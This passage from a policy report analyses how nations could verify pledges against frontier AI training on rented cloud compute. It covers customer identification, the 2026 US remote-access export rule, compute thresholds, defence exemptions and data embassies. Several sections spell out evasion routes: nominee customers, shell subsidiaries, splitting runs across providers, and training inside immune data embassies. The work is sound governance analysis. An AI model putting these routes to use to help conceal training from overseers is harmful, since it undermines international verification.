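The American proposal dealt with this by making each provider responsible for its foreign resellers. Each reseller would have needed an identification program that met the same standard, and the provider would have had ten days to give the department a copy when asked. If the provider received evidence that a reseller's program was failing, it would have had to take steps to close the account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Resellers would also have had to report large training runs to the provider, which would have passed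 the reports to the department.

This puts the duty on the company that deals with the customer. But the provider has no contract with a second reseller that buys from the first, and would have to rely on the first reseller to pass the duty on. The department could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat that information as confidential. For its cost estimates, it assumed that roughly half of American providers had at least one foreign reseller.

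A nominee customer is harder to find than a reseller because it claims to be the user. In the commissioned run, the start-up in B has its own founders and engineers, and it uses the chips itself. The provider would find nothing wrong in an ordinary ownership check, since A's ministry owns no part of the company. The start-up's link to A is in the contract for the model and the funding for the run. The American proposal asked for the source of payment, but mainly as a card, account or transaction number. To find the ministry, the provider would have to ask who is funding the run and who will receive the weights. The start-up could lie, but a false written answer would give the provider clear grounds to end its service.

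Customers can also divide their orders. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting deposits across days or accounts, a practice called structuring. A company could similarly split a training run of 10^26 FLOP among four providers, so that each saw only a quarter of it. Splitting a training run is less convenient than splitting cash, because developers prefer to train on a single closely connected cluster, but a company could still run successive stages of training with different providers.

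Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to find customers who split their computing among several providers. Competitors may fear that this would break antitrust law, so they ask the government for guidance. Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies compare lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Two providers could use it to find a shared customer and then add up its use. The method fails if the customer uses a different shell company and a different nominee with each provider.

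### Objections from providers

Cost is the easiest objection to measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, but this range is a poor guide to what any particular company would pay. The lower figure assumes 25 affected firms, and the higher one assumes 1,837 because it includes every telecommunications reseller in the United States, although most of them probably don't sell cloud computing. The higher figure also assumes that each firm opens only 1,000 affected accounts a year. At the bureau's rate of about 20 minutes and $39 per account, a provider with a million new foreign accounts would spend $39 million on those checks alone.

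Checking only customers above a compute threshold would cost much less in total than banks' checks do. Banks have to check millions of ordinary customers, and their effort against financial crime cost an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022, according to Egan and Heim. A joint project needs information about very few customers. Each check would also cost little compared with the customer's bill. At half the chips' peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours, which would cost the customer $112 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Even a $100,000 investigation would add less than 0.1% to that bill.

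Privacy is a stronger objection to checks on everyone. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about how the American proposal would affect companies, and users worldwide who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. A student who rented one server for an afternoon would have had to hand over the same basic details as a company with thousands of chips. A threshold would spare the student, but large customers would still have reason for concern, because a report on an AI company's next training run would be valuable to its competitors.

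Some critics doubted that the checks would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective. Others had warned in 2021 that skilled attackers would know how to evade identity checks. This is a serious problem when a hacker needs one cheap server for an hour and can pay with a stolen card. It is less serious for frontier training, because a customer hiding its identity needs a nominee that can sign a contract worth over $100 million and avoid exposure during months of contact with the provider.

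Providers also fear that customers will leave. After India's directions, several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN, removed their servers from the country instead of keeping the required records. Egan and Heim accept that American checks alone could push customers toward countries with weaker rules. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, supported the American identification requirement but advised the government to delay the AI reporting rules until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary ones.

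For a joint project, the customers who leave are a bigger problem than the lost sales. An ordinary company might move to a provider in a non-member state to avoid paperwork, but a company planning a forbidden training run has the strongest reason to move. If members adopt the same checks, that company can't avoid them by moving from one member state to another, but it can still use a provider outside the project that has enough chips.

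### What would providers have to share with a joint project?

A system like the American proposal would send its reports to one government, and the other members would have to trust that government to share them. It could withhold a report on a training run by a company from A, perhaps because A is an ally or because the report came from an intelligence investigation. The proposal also exempted American customers with only American owners, so it would have produced no reports on their training runs. If the United States made the same pledge as A, its partners would need those reports too.

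The joint project would need only a small part of each customer file. For an order near the threshold, it would need the names of the customer, its ultimate parent, any government behind it and whoever will receive the model. It would also need the type and number of chips, the sites, the dates, the estimated number of operations and, if the customer is continuing from an existing model, details of the earlier training. Home addresses, passport numbers and card numbers could stay with the provider unless an investigation required them.

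Someone would then have to add up these reports by model and by corporate group. A small office that works for all members could do this without showing each government every company's plans. It could give each company an identifier that all providers use, so that a subsidiary in B and its parent in A appear in the same group. When it found a match, the office would inform the state whose pledge was affected and the host state, if it was a member. Providers should also report the customers they refuse, since those customers may try another provider the next day.

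Reports would need to arrive sooner than under the American proposal, which allows 15 days after a transaction, or 30 if it came through a reseller. A cluster as large as the one in Tencent's cancelled lease could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in nine days. A provider would therefore have to report such an order before giving the customer access, and wait until the office confirmed that the run was allowed. Providers should also keep the records for more than two years, because a dispute about a hidden run might begin only when someone finds the model in use.

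Members would need a treaty or national law that authorizes sending this information abroad, since the American proposal would let providers share identity records with third parties only where the law allowed it. Egan and Heim describe two precedents from banking. The Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units, which exchange information about money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them, and banks examine customers from those countries more closely. Providers in member states could do the same with resellers and shell companies from places that won't identify owners. They could refuse the small company from B until it proved who was paying for the run.

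## What does the US rule on remote access cover?

Since 19 November 2026, foreign data centers that can't show who their customers are have risked losing their supply of advanced American chips under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule is the closest thing in force to a system for controlling rented compute. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. It restricts other countries' companies, but a state could reuse parts of it to restrain its own.

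### How renting stayed legal

The bureau had advised that cloud computing fell outside its rules. In October 2023 it began requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to a National Law Review commentary (2026), the bureau did not specify whether the requirement covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company would only rent. Companies assumed that it did not cover them, and Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

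The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security delayed compliance so that companies could study the rule and comment on it. In May 2025, before compliance was due, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally removes it, including the control on weights, so US export law no longer specifically controls sending a finished model abroad.

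### Who needs a licence?

The main control is the new section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know the equipment is going to a data center that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close American ally.

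The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so it can allow a rental it considers harmless.

The control continues to apply after the chips arrive. Suppose a telephone company in C bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks, and in 2027 it leases 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. No hardware moves, but the bureau treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within C, which requires a licence. Whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware must obtain it, even an operator that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt. Suppliers who ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require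 one.

Data centers that already served covered companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau threatens those that miss the deadline with future export restrictions. The deadline applies to data centers that supply a "significant volume" of compute, but the rule does not define that term, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

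A 90-day grace period would be dangerous in a pledge about training, because a cluster the size of Tencent's cancelled lease could finish ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time at half its rated speed. A treaty could let existing customers keep running finished models during the transition but forbid them to start a frontier training run.

The rule does not require a licence for computing that a data center provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. The bureau exempts these systems because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. To use the exception, the exporter must file a report, and the system must not generate text, images, audio, video or software. The same chips could also train a language model, so somebody would have to monitor the work to know that the customer had kept to the permitted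 use.

### Training for someone else

The rule also covers computing that reaches a listed country's company through an intermediary. Suppose a Chinese company pays an independent start-up in country B to train a model on rented chips in country C. A supplier who knows of the arrangement needs a licence if the access is above the threshold, even though the start-up isn't Chinese. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau's preamble extends the control to customers that train models for a covered company, take part in such training or provide models to such a company.

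This adds something close to a recipient test to a control test, and a pledge would need both to cover affiliates and contractors. But "providing" models is a broad term that, read literally, could cover a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells a Chinese bank access to its chatbot. A pledge would need narrower wording that excludes ordinary subscriptions.

### Headquarters, ownership and control

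Law firms disagree about which customers the rule covers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies located in a listed country and companies owned or controlled by people or companies there. The bureau's summary of the licence requirement refers only to where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It mentions ownership and control as things that data centers and exporters have to investigate.

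The summary is the better guide to when a licence is needed. If a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a laboratory in Singapore, the data center should find out about the stake, but the stake alone would not make the laboratory a covered company. If the fund also controls the laboratory by contract, the laboratory's status is less certain. Holland & Knight thinks the bureau may be reading "ultimate parent" to include an entity that has control without majority ownership.

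A headquarters test is harder to escape than a registration test, because a new subsidiary in B still has the same ultimate parent. But it can fail when the parent moves. If a Chinese developer's founders transferred the whole business to a new company headquartered in Singapore, with no Chinese parent, the business might no longer be covered. The bureau says it requires ownership checks partly to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

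The bureau has also used a percentage test for a different group of companies. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, extends the restrictions on businesses on the Entity List or a list of military end users to any company that is at least 50 percent owned by such businesses. The rule adds up the stakes of listed owners, so two owners with 25 percent each are enough. Exporters must investigate further when a listed business holds a significant minority stake.

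The two tests can give opposite results for the same company. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, was not on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would not have affected its Indonesian rental unless listed companies owned at least half of INF Tech. The headquarters test covers the company simply because it is Chinese.

In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, ten days before the remote-access rule took effect. Unless the bureau extended the suspension, exporters now have to apply the tests in both rules.

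### Two layers of customer checks

A chip supplier now has to know something about its customer's customers. When a data center in Malaysia orders servers, the supplier should ask what checks the data center performs and whether people or companies from a listed country directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center will not or cannot answer, the bureau will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier then has to clear up the doubt, apply for a licence or cancel the sale.

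This removes an incentive that helped the Chinese developer in Malaysia, whose provider suggested working through a local company. A data center used to be safer if its records showed only a Malaysian customer. Now a data center that can't explain a customer may not get its next delivery of chips, and its lenders have reason to worry too.

The checks still depend on truthful answers. If a nominee deceives an honest data center, the data center will pass the wrong information to its supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that older contracts may not entitle the data center to ask its customers for this information. The pressure is also strongest when chips are sold. A data center that already has all the chips it needs must still apply for a licence if their use changes, but it may have no supplier asking questions.

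### The older 50 percent test

The bureau also explains in the new rule how it interprets the older control from October 2023, in section 744.23. It now says that sending chips "for an entity" in a listed country has always included sending them to a foreign data center where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's total computing power.

If this interpretation is right, some rentals that companies believed were legal involved unlicensed exports. The bureau invites the companies responsible to report themselves. The National Law Review commentary mocks the interpretation as the discovery of a rule that had supposedly always existed. The interpretation is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. The bureau could reply that it is regulating the shipment of chips to the data center,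 not the later rental.

The two tests catch different arrangements, as these examples with a single Chinese customer show.

| Chips in the foreign data center | Chips the customer rents | Share of the data center | Access in TPP | Which control applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | Neither |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | 744.23 |
| 20,000 H100s | 9,800 | 49% | 155 million | 744.24 |
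| 20,000 H100s | 12,000 | 60% | 190 million | Both |

Before November, a cautious supplier could have told data centers to keep 51 percent of their capacity for other customers. That would satisfy the older test, but in a large data center the remaining 49 percent can be enough for a frontier run. A pledge should use an absolute amount of compute, because a percentage allows more training in larger data centers.

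### What can 12,000,000 TPP train?

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Five of the 32 Blackwell racks that INF Tech reportedly rented would also exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive 26,900,000 TPP each year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

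Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. At 40 percent of the rated speed, compared with the 50 percent assumed for the clusters in Southeast Asia, machines exactly at the threshold would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year.

| Size of the training run | Time needed at the threshold |
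|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose | 39 days |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 116 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years |
| 10^27 FLOP, Forethought's limit | 106 years |

A Chinese company could thus train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on rented chips in about four months without exceeding the threshold. In a year it could almost reach 10^25 FLOP, or it could pass that mark in about ten months if the chips ran at half their rated speed. It could not complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the US threshold is stricter than a pledge at that level but too lax for the draft by Scher and colleagues.

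The effect of a limit on FLOP also depends on how it counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations, which TPP doesn't show. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, but its TPP stays the same because each operation has half as many bits. If the company trained entirely with 8-bit numbers and a treaty counted every operation equally, the total after 90 days would be 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.3 × 10^24.

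The threshold is low partly because the bureau wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running them takes fewer chips. A low threshold also makes it harder to split a training run among data centers. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of the rated speed, a company that stayed within the threshold at each data center would have to rent from 39 of them.

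Those data centers might not count separately anyway, because the rule adds up capacity across linked data centers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. If a company connected 39 sites to train one model, the bureau could argue that they were linked, although the operators might reply that only their customer's software connected them. The definition would be much harder to apply if the company trained at one site and then carried the weights to another for the next stage. A pledge that counts all the training behind a set of weights would not have this problem.

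Descriptions of the threshold also differ on whether to combine customers. WilmerHale describes it as access by covered companies, in the plural, at a data center, while Katten describes it as access by a single company. The bureau uses both forms in its introduction to the rule. If each customer is counted separately, one data center could give ten unrelated Chinese companies access to 700 H100s each without reaching the threshold.

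### The five countries and the Emirates

Under a separate requirement, chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence regardless of who will use them, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. In deciding, it considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and whether it cooperates with American officials. The commerce secretary can add more countries, and the bureau is considering sanctions such as import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion.

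For recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, monthly reports replace this licence. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article. Members of a joint project would want the same details for a register of large clusters. But only the US government receives the reports, and they record where American companies' chips are, not what anyone trains on them.

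The rule treats the United Arab Emirates separately. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the country into a more trusted group and allowed its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. Others there still need a licence, but the bureau applies a presumption of approval. Holland & Knight describe this licence requirement as new, while A&O Shearman link it to the July decision. The bureau's summary of the November rule supports A&O Shearman's account, because it lists only the five other countries as additions.

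Section 744.24 applies in every foreign country, so even an approved company in the Emirates would need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a Chinese developer.

### Data centers and chips outside the rule

The rule's largest omission is chips in American data centers. Section 744.24 does not apply to them because they have never left the country. A Chinese company could rent 50,000 H100s in Texas without a licence under that section, although renting 1,000 in Norway would require one. The stalled 2024 identity proposal would have covered the Texas rental.

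This omission would matter even more in a pledge. A's pledge would be worthless if it restricted only the computing its companies use abroad. A joint project could not ignore the United States, which has three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

American authority also depends on which chips a data center uses. The bureau claims jurisdiction over many chips made abroad with American technology, and keeps it when a foreign manufacturer puts one in its own server. But if a data center in C uses only processors outside American jurisdiction, it needs no American licence, whoever the customer is. This gap is modest today because American designs dominate the market, but it will become more important if Chinese manufacturers begin to export large numbers of competitive chips.

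### Does the bureau have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the bureau power over exports, but it does not clearly cover a service that a foreign company provides in a foreign country. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has authority for every part of the rule. The bureau's authority is strongest for the requirement on new shipments, since governments commonly refuse to allow exports for particular uses. Its authority for the requirement on chips already abroad is more doubtful, because a data center transfers no goods when it accepts a new customer.

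The bureau had supported a bill to settle the matter, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over a network. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. That vote alone did not change the law, although Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, treated it as a sign that geography no longer limited the controls. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

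Even with the rule in force, the bill could give the bureau a firmer basis for regulating existing data centers abroad, because it would grant a power over access instead of shipment. It might also let the bureau restrict rentals inside the United States. Without the bill, the rule is open to challenge in court, though a challenge would be difficult because the 2018 act exempts the bureau's decisions from most ordinary review of agency rules. A company would probably have to show that the bureau had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

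The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this unusual credit as evidence that departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

### Is the rule wise?

Supporters can argue that the old policy was plainly inconsistent, because it barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips but let them rent the same ones. Michael Lawler, the Republican who introduced the House bill, called cloud access "a real tool to sidestep" the export restrictions (Associated Press, 2026). If rented chips supply a third of China's frontier training compute, as ChinaTalk estimates, losing most of them would probably delay some model releases. The bureau argues that such models could help with weapons, cyberattacks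 and disinformation.

Rentals also gave the United States a possible source of intelligence. When a Chinese developer rents 10,000 chips from an American or allied company, the provider knows when the cluster is busy and can cut off access. If the developer moves to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, American officials lose both advantages. DeepSeek reportedly already trains on Huawei chips.

This argument would be stronger if the government had required providers to report what they knew, because providers have volunteered little. Intelligence agencies may have learned more in secret. Case-by-case licensing could also preserve some of this information if the bureau approved certain rentals on the condition that the provider report how the customer used the chips.

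Retaliation is a more serious risk. China used its control over rare earths to get the Affiliates Rule suspended, and it could demand the same for this rule. Washington might then drop the rule just after data centers in Malaysia had turned away their largest customers to comply with it. In any case, much of the burden falls on suppliers and host countries, through checks, lost rentals and delays.

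The rule is easier to defend as a way to slow Chinese developers for a year or two than as a lasting control. Its effect will depend on how many licences the bureau grants and how quickly Chinese companies can replace the lost chips, neither of which was clear in the rule's first weeks.

### Turning the rule into a pledge

A government could apply much of section 744.24 to its own companies. If the Netherlands took part in a joint project, for example, Dutch law could require any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the Netherlands to get permission before using more than a set amount of compute abroad, directly or through an intermediary. The American provisions on linked data centers and later changes of use would need little rewording to fit this law.

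A Dutch threshold would need to differ from the American one. Chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed need about 127 million TPP, or 8,000 H100s, to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. A threshold at that level would be more than ten times the American one and would not affect most ordinary cloud customers. Crossing it would not break the pledge, but the company would have to explain what it was doing and let the project check that explanation.

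The presumption about silence would also be useful, but it should apply to customers as well as suppliers. If a Dutch company rented 20,000 H100s in C for 100 days and refused to release its usage records, the other members could presume that it had trained a frontier model. The Dutch government would then have to disprove this or punish the company. Without the presumption, the company could wait for its provider to delete the logs.

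The United States can threaten a data center operator in C because the operator wants American chips. The Netherlands could not copy this source of power, and Dutch law would bind mainly the customer. A joint project that included the United States could use the American power. American suppliers already have to ask data centers about customers from 22 countries and Macau, and the bureau could add a question about whether large customers from the project's members had permission for a frontier run.

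Other members would still depend on Washington to enforce that condition, including against American companies. Under the present rule, the bureau alone decides which rentals to license. Under a pledge, the members would have to approve exceptions jointly, because otherwise each government could license its own companies to do what it had promised to prevent.

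## What if the customer is a government agency or the host country will not look?

A government can also rent the chips itself. If A's army trained a frontier model in C, the run would plainly be A's own act, and nobody would have to trace shareholders to establish that. But armies classify their contracts, and A's government would be hiding the run instead of looking for it. The other members of the joint project would have to learn of the run from the provider, from C or from a leak.

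### An Israeli intelligence unit on Microsoft's cloud

A 2025 case shows how much a provider can learn about a secretive government customer, although it involved stored recordings, not AI training. On 6 August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One of the articles, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked company documents.

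Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Its commander wanted to keep the calls of millions of people, and in late 2021 he won Microsoft's support for a separate area within Azure. By early 2022, engineers from both sides were in daily contact about it. The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on servers in the Netherlands, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of army units were Microsoft customers, so it is unclear from the documents how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

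Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

In May 2025, before the story came out, Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews, one by an outside firm, had found no breach of its terms by Israel's defence ministry. It acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. After the story, Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate again. The investigators examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files.

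In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told Microsoft's employees on 25 September that these were enough to support parts of the story. The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions and kept the rest of its business with the ministry. The damage to the unit may have been small. According to Lawfare, Israeli officials claimed that the unit had expected the decision and backed up the data. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

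A provider could measure a secret training run from its billing records in the same way. But in this case the first reviews found nothing wrong, even though the customer used no shell company and Microsoft's engineers helped build the system. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The cutoff came 50 days after the Guardian published its report, which is long enough for a customer with 23,400 H100s to complete half of a 10^26 FLOP run.

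Microsoft acted because its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance. A provider has no comparable reason to prohibit a large training run, which is a valuable order, so the ban would have to come from a treaty or from C's law. The Israeli unit went ahead even though officials had taken the risk from host-state law seriously. In 2022 the Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting Israel's cloud services, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

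Microsoft is reviewing how it oversees its employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. If a provider's local staff in A hold clearances from A's government, A's secrecy laws may forbid them to tell headquarters about a customer's hidden training run. Microsoft is also changing how it reviews national-security contracts before signing them. Providers could use that stage to ask whether the agency plans a frontier training run.

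### Contractors and state-funded institutes

At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have tried to get restricted American technology through clouds in third countries, Tan writes in his article on cloud controls. The number matches a Reuters review of public tender documents from August 2024. According to one document, Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for access to A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary. At $2 an hour, that would buy 14,000 H100-hours, or about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP at half speed, which is a fortieth of the lowest limit anyone has proposed for a frontier run. The reporters found these purchases only because the buyers advertised them, which an army with a secret program would not do.

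A state-funded institute would still make a good proxy. Suppose A's defence ministry gives a university laboratory a general research grant. The laboratory rents chips in C in its own name, trains a model and shares the weights with the ministry. The provider sees a genuine university, and A can call the run academic research. A pledge could avoid a dispute over this by defining "agency" to include any institute that gets more than half of its budget from the state.

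If the agency hired a private contractor, the ban on commissioning a run would apply, but the contract might be secret and A's ordinary auditors might have no right to read it. A would therefore have to assign an official with the necessary clearance to check secret contracts for frontier runs, and the other members would have to decide how far to trust that official.

### Exemptions for defence and intelligence

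Governments often exempt military and national-security work from their rules on AI. The EU AI Act's exemption for military, defence and national-security systems covers private contractors as well as armies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and lets parties exclude activities that protect their national security.

In the EU, the exemption ends if someone later uses the system for civilian purposes, but that would be too late for a pledge about training. For example, A's defence ministry could pay a company to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the training data would be the same text, code and mathematics that a commercial developer uses, so only the contract would make the run military. By the time the ministry released the model for civilian use, A would already have the frontier model it had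 promised not to train. A pledge that exempted defence would let A go on training frontier models, as long as every run went through the defence ministry.

Governments have serious reasons to want an exemption. Inspectors might learn where a secret cluster is, what intelligence the model was trained on or which weapons it helps to design. A state might also fear that its rivals are cheating and want to keep the option of catching up. A joint project that ignored the concern about secrecy might lose members with large armed forces, but exempting states so that they could catch up would defeat the purpose of the pledge.

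Nuclear inspection rules contain a narrower exemption. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, for example. It must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much it has withdrawn, and it is still barred from making a bomb. No state had used this provision when Australia and Brazil began talks with the agency about their submarine plans, so its reliability is unproven.

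A training pledge could follow the same pattern. The armed forces could keep a cluster's location and work secret but report how many chips it has, and the ban on frontier runs would still apply. Members might accept this for a cluster of up to 6,400 H100s, since even 6,400 would need about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. But a reported chip count would give them very little assurance about a military cluster of 100,000.

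Armed forces might also agree not to rent large amounts of compute abroad. Some people in Unit 8200 were uneasy about keeping sensitive information overseas, and one source thought buying servers would have been much cheaper. An agency with enough chips at home would give up little by agreeing.

### Data centers that the host may not enter

State immunity limits the power of C's courts over A's government and its property, but it gives an ordinary cloud customer little protection. Courts in most countries will hear a dispute about a foreign government's commercial contract, and the provider can close the ministry's account without touching A's property. If A's army owns the servers, C's courts could hardly let anyone seize them, because military property has strong protection. But immunity alone does not keep C's inspectors out of a rented hall. To keep them out, A would need a diplomatic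 mission, a military base with suitable terms or a special agreement.

Estonia has such an agreement for its "data embassy", a server room in Luxembourg that stores what the Estonian government would need if its main servers failed. Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill asking Luxembourg's parliament to approve the agreement, contains the full text. No Luxembourg official may enter the room without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. The room and the data are exempt from search and seizure, and Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not restrict them.

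Luxembourg's government told parliament that the room is not an embassy in the legal sense, and Luxembourg's law fills any gaps that international and EU law leave. The agreement therefore gives Estonia less than Siim Sikkut, then its chief information officer, suggested when he called the room "our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019). Estonia wanted a treaty because it was unclear whether a host would treat a server rack like a consulate, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*.

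Estonia probably could not lawfully train a frontier model in the room, because the agreement is for hosting data and information systems and forbids any use that conflicts with that purpose. But Luxembourg is not allowed to go in and check. It could end the agreement with 24 months' notice. If it suspected a breach, it could also start arbitration, in which each side has two months to name its arbitrator. After three months, either side could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill any empty seats. A 100-day training run could be over before the tribunal had all its members.

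This matters little for a room full of backups. Monaco opened a similar one in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Newer schemes are linked to far more computing power. In January 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 launched a framework for "digital embassies", in which two governments agree in advance whose law governs data and systems on foreign soil. The National (2026) links the framework to the five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, one percent of the campus's power could run 35,700 of them, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 66 days.

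Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI* reports that the UAE has discussed such embassies with India. India plans to host some, according to Mint's *Data embassies, sovereign cloud at the heart of India's data centre roadmap*.

A Saudi draft law from April 2025 would create three kinds of hub. A Private Hub would serve one foreign government and operate under that government's law, with extensive diplomatic-style privileges. An Extended Hub would let an operator serve itself or its subscribers, also under the law of the guest country. In a Virtual Hub, a Saudi provider would serve ordinary customers under the law of the state where each customer is domiciled or incorporated, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft as of May 2026, according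 to CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

The Private Hub is the worst of these for a pledge, because A's defence ministry could train a model there under A's own law. The Virtual Hub could help, because courts in the customer's home state could order the disclosure or preservation of its data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders unless they saw a threat to vital interests, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*. If A's company rented chips in such a hub, A's courts could therefore obtain records that they normally can't reach. The company could avoid this by renting through its subsidiary in B, since B's courts would then have the power to order disclosure.

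A host could still inspect a data embassy with the customer state's consent. Luxembourg needs only Estonia's approval to enter Estonia's data embassy, and Estonia could give it in advance. A joint project could ask an entrant to do the same for every data embassy, foreign base and leased hall where it has a large cluster. Governments are already developing standard terms for these sites. The framework in the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) covers access rights and audit oversight, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). A clause on inspecting for frontier training would fit there.

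Data centers at sea or in orbit are too small to matter much yet. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plans to convert a ship into a floating data center. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, so A's company could choose a lenient flag. But a ship connected to power and cables at a port in C must also obey C's law. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100, which would need about 6,400 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The Outer Space Treaty also makes each state responsible for its private companies' activities in space and requires it to authorize and supervise those activities. A pledge could apply the same rule to training on the ground.

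### What host states want

Most host states have no part in anyone's secret program. They want investment and a steady supply of chips, and many also want to stay out of other countries' disputes.

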